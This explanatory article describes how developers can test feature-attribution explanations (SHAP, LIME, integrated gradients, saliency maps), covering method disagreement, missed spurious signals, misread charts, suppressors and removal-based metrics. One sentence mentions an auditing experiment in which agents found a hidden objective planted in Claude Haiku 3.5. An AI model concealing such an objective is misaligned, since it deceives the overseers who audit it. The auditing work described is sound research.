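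Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants, so one method's order partly reversed the other's. For a network that sorted news by topic, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. The researchers had increased the number of samples until the scores settled, so sampling noise explains little of the disagreement.

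Some of the disagreement is harmless. On the tables, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input's value, but the first pair disagreed with the second. Only the second pair accounts for how far the applicant is from a reference, so those methods can give a feature with a steep gradient a score of 0 if the applicant's value equals the reference value. Sarpong and Commey think the question of which of two such explanations is correct is usually ill-posed.

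Developers seldom resolve disagreements between explanations by working out what each method measures. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to another 25 people, about half of them from industry. Participants who saw a disagreement involving KernelSHAP sided with it 66.7% of the time. About a third of the reasons participants gave for their choices concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements in their own work, 7 relied on personal rules of thumb, 5 had no way to resolve them, and only 2 suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. Going by intuition is especially risky because developers then reject the explanations most likely to reveal something unexpected about the model.

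Explanations can also change because the model has changed. With the duplicated delinquency record, retraining can move the weight from one bureau's column to the other's without changing any prediction. An explanation then has to reverse its ranking of the two columns, be wrong about one of the models, or leave the columns unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version of this for correlated features, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof. Averaging the scores over many retrained models would give the two columns roughly equal scores, which is useful for learning about the data but doesn't describe the one model that refused the applicant.

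*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting for how much agreement the developer wants. But methods can agree and still be wrong, as the GPT-2 experiment showed. Finding out why methods disagree is more informative. To do this, a developer can give both tools the same reference and output scale, then change the disputed feature and run the model.

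### Explanations miss the fault

A faulty model can also produce explanations that look normal. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this by planting irrelevant signals in training images. In one case, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every hand X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty, and the network learned to estimate age from the tag. They also planted stripes and a blurred background, and repeated the tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

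The table below shows how closely each method's heat map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical. All the images contained the tag, but only some of the models relied on it.

| Method | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
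| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal map better when the model ignored the tag. A developer who sees a highlighted tag on one of these maps therefore learns very little about whether the model uses it.

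A developer who doesn't suspect the tag is worse off, because they may look only at images without one, where the maps can't highlight it. On hand X-rays without the tag, maps from the faulty and sound models differed for three of the four methods. But a developer normally has no sound model for comparison, and even with one, they couldn't tell the cause from a difference between two maps. The blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers knew to look for it.

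Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how much an output depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it did not detect the blur. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. When an image contained the planted signal, more of the top-ranked images contained it too, so this method also requires the user to first pick an image that contains the signal.

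The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For the faulty classifier, the median answer was 4 out of 5 without an explanation and 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation. So the explanations made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the classifier. When the researchers warned participants about possible irrelevant signals, only those using concept activation rejected it, with a median of 2. These results all come from image networks and may not apply to models that use tables or text.

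In a newer experiment of this kind, the hidden-objective test on Claude Haiku 3.5, the agents with an NLA did better than these participants. This is probably because a sentence can name something the reader wasn't looking for, which a heat map can't do.

Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that each faulty model used its planted signal by adding the signal to images without it and counting how often the prediction switched to the class associated with that signal. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time and normal if it happened less than 10%. Developers can run the same test, which doesn't use explanations, for any shortcut they can think of. Testing the model on scans from a hospital with different tags and equipment is likely to reveal more about other shortcuts than looking at more heat maps of scans from the same source.

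### People trust charts they cannot read

Even an accurate explanation doesn't help a developer who misreads it. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used an additive model from InterpretML and its graphs, and five used a LightGBM model with SHAP. The researchers had built six common problems into the task and asked questions that pointed towards each one.

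| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| The data are from 1994 and may not fit the present | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Some high earners have an age of 38 because the real value is missing | 4 |
| Two columns contain the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours are in arbitrary categories | 3 |
| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 |

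Participants noticed an average of 2.5 problems each, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing one. But they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features looked the most important. They were less confident in the model than the people who saw the real charts, but they were no less willing to deploy it and found the explanations just as reasonable. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready for deployment. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant on the chart for a single prediction.

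The survey may overstate how careless developers are, since nobody was going to deploy the model and respondents could not run their own tests. But the 11 people in the first study could run tests and still missed most of the problems. Survey respondents with more experience gave lower deployment ratings. Respondents who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, which is some evidence for using readable models.

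Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP to study which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. The novices tended to treat SHAP's charts as the truth about the data. One remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, when in fact women were, and then decided that an individual prediction fitted this pattern.

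The experts, by contrast, checked SHAP against their own knowledge and often ignored it. When its charts showed signs of a fault in the data or the model, several experts blamed SHAP and trusted it even less. Only two recognized that SHAP wasn't at fault. On a quiz about the model, novices averaged 80.9% and experts 74.2%, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. The labels "novice" and "expert" are also relative, because every participant was between 21 and 30 years old.

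Naqvi and colleagues suggest that teams mix experts and novices to combine the experts' caution with the novices' willingness to explore, although their study did not test such teams. Kaur and colleagues recommend interactive tools that encourage people to slow down and ask follow-up questions. A team could also occasionally swap the feature names on a chart, as the survey did, to see whether its reviewers object.

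### A score does not predict the effect of a change

Someone who understands the axes can still draw the wrong conclusion. A positive score for credit utilization does not necessarily mean that higher utilization would raise the output, and a score of 0 does not necessarily mean that utilization makes no difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for attribution methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over the reference inputs. It is linear if, when the features do not interact, each feature's score depends only on that feature's part of the model.

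Suppose two models use only utilization, u, which runs from 0 to 1. The first model's output is 5u. The second model's output rises steadily from 0 at u = 0 to 6 at u = 0.6, then falls by 1 for every further 0.1. Both models output 4 for an applicant with u = 0.8 and 0 for a reference with u = 0, so every complete method must give utilization a score of 4 in both. But if the applicant's utilization rises to 0.9, the first model's output rises to 4.5 and the second's falls to 3.

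Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any score and any behaviour close to the input, there is a model with both. So no rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing across all possible models.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies over a range and that some of the reference values lie outside the small region around the input that the question is about. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to bend freely outside that region, as neural networks are. It doesn't cover the loan model, whose factors are all yes-or-no, or linear models, where a feature's effect is the same everywhere. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so the scores could still be informative about the models that training usually produces.

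The team trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the scores could predict if increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it would, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because the tests involved small changes near the input. On images, all the methods were about as bad as guessing. This is stronger evidence for developers than the theorem alone, because these were ordinary networks, not ones designed to be misleading.

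Despite the theorem, developers can still run the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input does, and a developer wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by at least 1%. The paper's formula for the chance of detecting this with n random runs is 1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ, which gives 92% after five runs. Checking ten features in combination takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Repeated runs therefore work well for testing a specific suspicion, but using them to search for one can take far more runs.

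### Attribution read as causation

Rerunning the model with a different input shows how the output would change, but the real outcome may not change. If the refused applicant pays off their cards, the loan model's predicted probability of default falls from 97.1% to 37.8%. If they borrow the money from a relative to do this, the credit bureau records low utilization and the lender approves the loan, but the applicant owes as much as before and may be just as likely to default.

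A feature can get a high score without being related to the outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Healthy blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to judge how unusual a patient's reading is. Statisticians call a feature like age a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove irrelevant variation from another feature.

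Suppose, with invented numbers, that healthy pressure is 100 + 0.5 × age, and the model's risk score is the patient's pressure minus that amount. A 60-year-old with a pressure of 150 has a score of 20, and a healthy 40-year-old with a pressure of 120 has a score of 0. With the 40-year-old as the reference, the explanation assigns +30 to the 60-year-old's pressure and −10 to their age. Age and the disease are unrelated, but the −10 makes it look as though being older protects against the disease. If the 60-year-old became ten years older, their healthy pressure would be 5 higher, and if their actual pressure also rose by 5, their score would stay at 20.

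The score of −10 correctly describes the model, but it is a mistake to treat it as a fact about the disease. If a clerk typed an age of 70 instead of 60, the risk score would fall from 20 to 15, so a developer looking for data errors needs to know that the model uses age.

That mistake can make a model worse. Suppose a doctor knows that age has nothing to do with the disease, sees the score the explanation gives age, and asks the developers to remove it. A healthy 70-year-old and an unwell 30-year-old can both have a blood pressure of 135, and without age the model cannot tell them apart. Before removing a suspicious feature, the team should retrain the model without it and compare the two versions' errors on new data.

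Haufe and colleagues show that Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance, partial dependence and counterfactual explanations can all assign importance to suppressors, which are features that improve a model's predictions but have no association with the outcome on their own. For Shapley values, this may depend on the value function. A model's weight on a suppressor can be arbitrarily large, so ignoring small scores does not solve the problem. Checking whether each feature is associated with the outcome on its own can expose a suppressor, but it can also make a feature that matters only in combination with others look irrelevant. To find out whether changing a feature would change the outcome, a developer needs an experiment or well-supported assumptions about what causes what. Sarpong and Commey note that studies using attribution rarely state such assumptions.

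### The 2026 dispute over post-hoc explanation

Problems like these have led some researchers to conclude that post-hoc explanation is the wrong goal. In February 2026, Afroogh and colleagues argued that users of complex models should rely on verified performance instead. They propose that experts in a field test a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify the model. They compare this to paracetamol, which people have taken safely for decades based on clinical testing, although scientists still do not fully understand how it works.

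One argument against relying on explanations is that an explanation of a complex model cannot be both faithful and easy to understand. A faithful explanation would be as complicated as the model, and a simple one would leave out or misrepresent what the model does. In some experiments, people trusted meaningless explanations about as much as real ones. In another study, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with help from a biased AI system that explained its advice, and their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not prevent this drop, but the figure doesn't separate any harm they caused from the harm caused by the biased advice.

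This argument, like Rudin's, applies only to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. Verification can also miss problems. The network that estimated age from a hospital tag would score very well on test images with the same tags, and could pass certification. Tests at other hospitals might catch the problem, but only if someone realizes that the tags could matter or happens to choose the right hospital.

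Haufe and colleagues, in the April 2026 version of their paper, want to repair explanation methods rather than abandon them. They complain that many methods are defined only by their own procedure. LIME's inventors, for instance, never specified which features it should highlight, so nobody can say when it is wrong. They say researchers should first state the question an explanation should answer, the assumptions it needs, and what would count as a correct answer, then test the method on artificial data where they know that answer. For example, a method meant to find features related to the outcome should give a suppressor a score of 0.

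This would make failures much easier to detect, though success on artificial data doesn't guarantee that the assumptions hold for real applicants or patients. Haufe and colleagues also argue that faithfulness to the model is not enough for many intended uses, since a perfectly faithful method would still give age a score in the blood-pressure example. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly regard faithfulness as necessary in most cases but insufficient, because an explanation can be correct and still too coarse to be useful.

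The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and Stefan Haufe is an author of both. Afroogh and colleagues criticize explanations meant to win users' trust. They explicitly exclude debugging from that criticism, accept that explanation tools are useful for it, and cite research in which developers benefited more than the tools' intended users.

Despite this criticism, explanations are still useful for debugging, because a developer can treat an explanation as a guess and check it. Anthropic's researchers did this when an NLA led them to suspect that the training data contained badly translated examples, and they searched the data for them. If the NLA had been wrong, they would have lost only the time spent searching. A patient or a loan applicant usually can't check an explanation this way. But checking an explanation helps developers find only the faults it points to. The participants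 in Adebayo and colleagues' study had nothing to check when the heat maps looked normal, so developers should not treat a normal-looking explanation as evidence that the model is sound.

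## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

When an explanation points to a fault in the training data, a developer can check the data. Most explanations have no outside record like that, so the developer has to test them against the model. Starting with the quickest tests saves time, because they can rule out a tool within an hour. The developer writes down what the explanation claims, tries the tool on a scrambled model and on models whose reasons are known, removes features from the input, and finally repeats the explanation under slightly different conditions.

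### Write down the claim

Suppose a tool explains the refused applicant's score of 3.5 by naming delinquency and many inquiries (c and d). This could mean that the score would fall a long way without them, which is true because it would fall by 5.5, to −2. It could also mean that these two factors are enough for a refusal, which is false because they give a score of only −0.5 by themselves. If the tool also gives Shapley values, a reader might take each one as the amount the score would fall without that factor, which is wrong for a and b.

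A claim is ready to test when it specifies the reference, the output scale and a result that would refute it. For example, a developer might claim that replacing c and d with the reference values lowers the log-odds by more than replacing two factors at random. But people who later read the explanation may understand it differently, and testing the developer's claim does not test their interpretation.

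### Scramble the model

The next step is to replace the model's weights with random numbers and run the tool again on the same input. The quantity to compute is

similarity(E(x, f), E(x, f_random))

where E is the explanation, x the input, f the trained model and f_random the scrambled one. If the two explanations are nearly the same, the tool can't be describing anything the model learned.

Changing the loan model's weights from 4, 3 and 2.5 to 0.6, −1 and 2 changes the Shapley values from 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 to 0.3, 0.3, −1 and 2. A tool that scored each factor by how rare it is among past applicants might produce output that looks sensible to a loan officer, but the output would be the same for both models.

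In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what an image network has learned. They reset the network's layers to random values one after another, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network was random. These maps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither the model nor its training data.

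In a second test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorize them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although these networks had learned no general connection between digits and labels.

Other researchers soon found that a tool can fail the first test even when its explanations depend on the model. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, had reported that random and trained networks produced similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018). Part of the dispute was about whether to compare the scores with or without their signs. In the full paper, integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network were randomized.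 But when the comparison kept the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

The outline remains visible because integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and the reference. On a black background with a black reference, only the digit's pixels can get a nonzero score, whatever the weights are. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that this multiplication makes explanations look alike across different weights, and also found that the conclusions from images did not carry over directly to text.

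The choice of task matters too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two more basic objections. First, a tool that outputs pure noise gets an excellent result, because two noisy maps have nothing in common. This favours plain gradients, which are noisy in deep networks. Second, resetting only the upper layers leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't make it affect the output, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both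 before and after the reset. In one network whose connections skip layers, the class scores stayed strongly correlated after a layer was reset. Guided backpropagation does badly on the scrambling test, but it did clearly better than plain gradients and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and observed the output.

If a tool gives nearly the same explanation for a model with completely scrambled weights, that is a good reason to distrust it for debugging, provided the comparison kept the signs of the explanation's values. A changed explanation shows only that the weights affect it somehow, and the size of the change is no basis for ranking tools.

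Extra controls make the result easier to interpret. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather-forecasting networks, scrambles the weights with five different seeds. It compares the trained model's explanation with each random model's, the random models' explanations with each other, and all of them with the raw input. If the explanations of two random models are very similar, the tool is adding a pattern of its own. A variant described in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) measures how much more complex the explanation becomes when the model is random, instead of comparing maps.

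The opposite control changes the model's internals but not its behaviour, so the explanation should stay the same. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, includes a test of this kind. Suppose the lender starts recording delinquency as 1 or 2 instead of 0 or 1, and the formula subtracts the extra 1, so every applicant's score is unchanged. A method that multiplies each gradient by the raw input now gives delinquency 6 instead of 3, while delinquency's Shapley value stays at 3 as long as the reference is recoded too.

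Scrambling takes only as long as a few extra explanations, but it requires the model's weights, which outside auditors usually can't get.

### Try models whose reasons are known

The loan model is a useful test because anyone can read the right answer off its formula. For a bigger test, developers can generate artificial data, or plant a signal in real data as Adebayo and colleagues did with hospital tags in 2022. They can then measure what share of the k highest-scoring features are known to matter. A tool that does no better than chance on an easy artificial case isn't worth trying on a real one. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because the real model may be far more complicated.

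The answer key is also easy to get wrong. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, built a dataset with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label. All 16 also contained varying amounts of the same random disturbance. A linear model trained on this dataset will generally use the other 12 features as well, because they help it estimate the disturbance and subtract it. They are suppressors, like age in the blood-pressure example. An explanation that gives them no weight correctly identifies which features are related to the label, but it misstates which features the model uses.

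A developer can avoid this by checking which features the finished model uses, for instance by changing one at a time, before treating the planted answer as correct. Even then, an interaction like the one between history and utilization may have no single correct attribution.

### Remove the features and watch the output

Removal tests come in several forms. Two of the best known apply to an explanation that names a set of features, R:

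comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency loss = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Here, s is the model's score. An explanation does well if comprehensiveness is high, meaning the output depended on the named features, and sufficiency loss is low, meaning those features alone nearly reproduce the output. The original definitions use the probability of the predicted class for text models and remove features by deleting words. The table below instead uses the loan model's log-odds and replaces removed factors with the reference value of 0. It omits pairs that only swap a for b, since the two are interchangeable.

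| Named factors | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | −0.5 | 4 | −2 | 5.5 |
| a, c | −3.5 | 7 | −3 | 6.5 |
| a, d | −3 | 6.5 | −3.5 | 7 |
| c, d | −2 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 4 |

The set {a, c} does better than {c, d} on comprehensiveness, 7 to 5.5, because removing a short history eliminates the whole joint effect of 4. It does worse on sufficiency, with a loss of 6.5 against 4, because keeping a short history without high utilization adds nothing to the score.

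Neither measure has a natural passing score, so the developer needs a comparison. A pair chosen at random averages about 6.1 on both measures. The pair {c, d}, which has the two largest Shapley values, does worse than chance on comprehensiveness but much better than chance on sufficiency. The pair {a, c} does better than chance on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency.

Comprehensiveness also misses features that can substitute for each other. Suppose a model adds 3 points whenever either of two credit bureaus reports a delinquency. If both report one, removing one bureau's record changes nothing, so an explanation that names only that record gets 0. Removing both records would reveal the effect.

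Infidelity tests the numbers in an attribution instead of a set of names. It treats each feature's number as a prediction of how far the score will fall when that feature is removed, adds up the predictions for everything removed together, and averages the squared error:

infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

A lower score is better, and 0 means every prediction was right. The score depends on which removals the developer tries. For the loan model, we can compare the Shapley values (2, 2, 3, 2.5) with the gradients at the applicant's inputs (4, 4, 3, 2.5).

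| Factors removed at a time | Infidelity of the Shapley values | Infidelity of the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0 |
| Two | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Three | 2 | 8 |
| All four | 0 | 16 |

The gradients predict the effect of each single removal exactly but are far off for the whole gap, because they count the joint effect twice. A related metric, faithfulness correlation, measures only whether larger predicted falls go with larger actual falls. The exact Shapley values have a correlation of −0.75 when the test removes one factor at a time, 0.45 when it removes two and 0.95 when it removes three. A developer who saw only the −0.75 would probably suspect a software bug.

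Deletion and insertion curves test a ranking. For a deletion curve, the tool removes features from the most to the least important and records the score after each step. A good ranking makes the score drop early, so a low average is better. An insertion curve starts from the reference and restores features in the same order, and a high average is better. For the loan model, averaging the five points on each curve gives:

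| Order of factors | Deletion average (lower is better) | Insertion average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| c, d, a, b (Shapley values) | −2 | −1.3 |
| a, b, c, d (LIME, narrow neighbourhood) | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| a, c, d, b | −2.5 | −2.4 |

The last order is the best possible one for deletion but the worst of these three for insertion. As with single sets, a developer can compare a method's curve with the curves for random orders. An average can hide differences between inputs, so it also helps to look at the curves for a few individual inputs.

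### When removal creates inputs the model has never seen

Setting a yes-or-no factor to 0 still describes an applicant who could exist, but painting half of a photograph grey creates an image unlike any in the training data. If the model's output then drops sharply, the cause could be either the missing information or the strangeness of the image.

Hooker and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar inputs can lower a model's accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, the accuracy of a standard image network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. The same kind of network, trained from scratch on the altered photographs, reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the first network failed mainly because the inputs were unfamiliar.

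Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Run the explanation method on every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image, say 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set, and repeat for other shares.
5. Compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

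A method passes if removing the pixels it ranks as most important reduces accuracy faster than removing random ones. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random choice. Two methods that combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image did far better. One averages the squared gradients, and the other takes the variance of the gradients.

This test takes so much computation that few developers would run it to choose a heat map. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 networks.

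ROAR also tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose the loan model uses the first bureau's delinquency record, c, and ignores e, the identical record from the second bureau. An explanation that names c is correct. But after a tester removes c and retrains, the new model uses e and predicts just as well, so c seems not to matter. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone, and suggest watching for a sudden drop as a larger share of the inputs is removed.

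Even a clear drop in accuracy can be misleading. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing half of each bird photograph, neither of which used any information about the model. The retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy when scattered random pixels were removed, but only 28.2% when one random rectangle was removed. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, while a rectangle can cover the whole bird.

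A method can therefore improve its ROAR result by producing blobs instead of dots. Song and colleagues blurred the heat maps of many methods. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the result on a later variant called ROAD in 78 of 81. Some of the improvements were small, and the results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive. Still, anyone who runs ROAR should compare each map with a blurred version of it and with random rectangles.

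For a developer with one finished model, I would keep the model fixed and repeat the removal with different replacements, such as noise, blur and values from other real inputs. If the named features matter with every replacement, the effect is less likely to come from the model seeing unfamiliar inputs. ROAR is better suited to researchers who want to know which features in a dataset carry information.

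### Repeat it with new seeds and nearby inputs

The first part is to rerun any tool that uses random sampling. In the loan model, the exact Shapley values are 2 for history, 2 for utilization and 2.5 for inquiries. Estimates from ten random feature orders rank history or utilization above inquiries in about a third of runs, compared with about 1% of runs when using 100 orders. A ranking passes if it stays the same across random seeds. Developers should report features that keep changing places as tied.

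The second part is to change the input slightly and see how much the explanation moves. Seth and colleagues measure this with

sensitivity = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ|

where n is the number of features, aᵢ is a feature's original score and a′ᵢ is its score after a small change to the input. Low values mean that the explanation is stable. The units are those of the scores, so 0.1 could be trivial for one model and large for another.

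A low value is reassuring only if the model's behaviour is steady around that input. The smallest change the loan model allows to the refused applicant's history is from short to long. The Shapley value of utilization then falls from 2 to 0, which is correct because high utilization has no effect for applicants with a long history. An explanation that kept the value at 2 would look more stable but would be wrong.

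An explanation can be stable without being faithful to the model. An edge detector gives the same result on every run, and nearly the same result for two similar photographs, without examining the model. A tool that attributed every credit refusal to delinquency would be just as stable. Developers can also make explanations steadier by changing the model. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced the sharp-cornered functions inside a network with smooth ones and got better infidelity results. That helps a team willing to deploy the smoother network, but an explanation of that network may not be accurate for the original.

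### Which measure should count?

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to think about measures that disagree. They show that a removal test involves three choices:

- Comparisons: which altered inputs to set beside the original
- Judgement: what counts as a good response from the model at each one
- Combination: how to turn the separate judgements into one number

Infidelity draws alterations from a distribution chosen by the user, calculates the squared error of the explanation's prediction for each, and averages the errors. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each use a single comparison. Comprehensiveness removes the named features and rates an explanation higher if the model's score falls, while sufficiency keeps only those features and rates an explanation higher if the score stays high. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of features of a fixed size and combines the results with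 a correlation instead of an average. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing measures in this form and prove that each version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

They also construct a model with four yes-or-no features and score three attributions for it on infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Each metric gives its best score to a different attribution. The scores are exact, so more computing power would not resolve the disagreement. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both correct about the loan model, but they measure different properties of it.

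Because a list of important features doesn't specify what "important" means, Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the developer has to justify the choice of measure by the explanation's purpose. If someone wants to find a mistyped entry, they should compare results when one factor is replaced at a time, which gives utilization its full effect of 4. If a lender wants to know whether a shorter application form would lead to the same decisions, sufficiency fits better. A measure that removes only one factor at a time would be a poor way to divide up the entire gap between two applicants. Shanklin and colleagues work through such an argument for the reasons that lenders give refused applicants.

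Their framework covers only tests that keep the model fixed and compare its scores on different inputs. It leaves out ROAR, the scrambling test, and the view that an explanation must describe the model's internal steps. Leaving out that view makes the field look more united than it is, because the people who hold it have the most fundamental disagreement. This hardly matters to a developer who has already chosen to test inputs and outputs. Writing down the three choices takes a few minutes and makes it much harder to switch measures after seeing the results.

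### Settings that change the winner

After choosing a measure, the developer still has to set its options. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) show how much these can matter in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They used a deletion test on images of handwritten digits, replacing pixels first with random noise and then with a blurred copy of the image. Both replacements are common in published research. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time and divides it among the inputs.

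| Method | Replaced with noise (lower is better) | Replaced with blur (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Plain gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

The plain gradient comes first when patches are replaced with noise, and LRP comes first when they are blurred. Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched 18 combinations of patch size, replacement and scaling for the one that most favoured a chosen method. On a set of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods come first. They had less success on a large set of ordinary photographs, where LRP never came first.

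Their remedy is to rank the methods under every reasonable combination and average the ranks:

mean resilience rank = (1/|A|) × Σ R(a)/M

Here A is the set of combinations, M is the number of methods, and R(a) is a method's rank under combination a, from 0 for the lowest score to M − 1 for the highest. In a deletion test, a low average rank is good. Over four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the plain gradient 0.41. The ranks varied so much between combinations that LRP and KernelSHAP are practically tied.

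Averaging makes it harder to pick a setting that makes one method look good, but someone still chooses which combinations to include and can choose them to favour one method. Adding or dropping a method can also change the other methods' averages. Each added option requires more computation.

Another problem arises if the list mixes different questions. In the infidelity table for the loan model, the gradients score better than the Shapley values with one factor removed, the same with two, and worse with three or four, so the Shapley values get the better average rank. That average is irrelevant to someone looking for a mistyped entry, because only the result with one factor removed concerns them. It makes more sense to decide which comparisons the claim requires and then average over the options that don't affect its meaning, such as whether to fill gaps with noise or blur.

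Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, examined versions of integrated gradients that replace the straight line from the reference to the image with a curved path made by an image generator. Earlier papers had reported large gains on deletion and insertion tests, but they had changed the reference and the path together. Kavak and Wachinger changed them one at a time. Results were as good or better when they straightened the curved paths. Giving each image a reference meant for another image improved the deletion results in every setting. A reference of plain random noise, with no generator, did as well as the computationally heavy methods or better.

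One rival method also steered its paths with a reward trained on the same measure that its inventors used to evaluate it. A good result on a measure that shaped the method is weak evidence of faithfulness. The useful controls are a simple version of the same method and a measure that played no part in its design.

### Software for the tests

Three open-source packages cover much of this testing. Quantus has the widest range of measures, and OpenXAI focuses on comparing attribution methods. Seth and colleagues' xai_evals, from the company Arya.ai, generates explanations and evaluates them.

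OpenXAI's two main faithfulness measures add random noise to features instead of removing them. PGI disturbs the features ranked highest and averages the size of the change in the prediction, which should be large. PGU disturbs all the other features, and the change should be small. Both ignore the direction of the change, so a feature that pushed the prediction down counts as much as one that pushed it up.

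| Package | What it measures | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Quantus | Faithfulness, stability, complexity, position in an image, response to scrambled weights, and mathematical requirements | Choosing a measure that fits the claim, and setting replacements, patch sizes and scaling |
| OpenXAI | Effects of disturbing the important features and the others, with artificial data available | Choosing the noise, and deciding whether results on artificial data apply to the real model |
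| xai_evals | Faithfulness, sensitivity, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and several simpler counts | Checking which formula the code uses and which direction is good |

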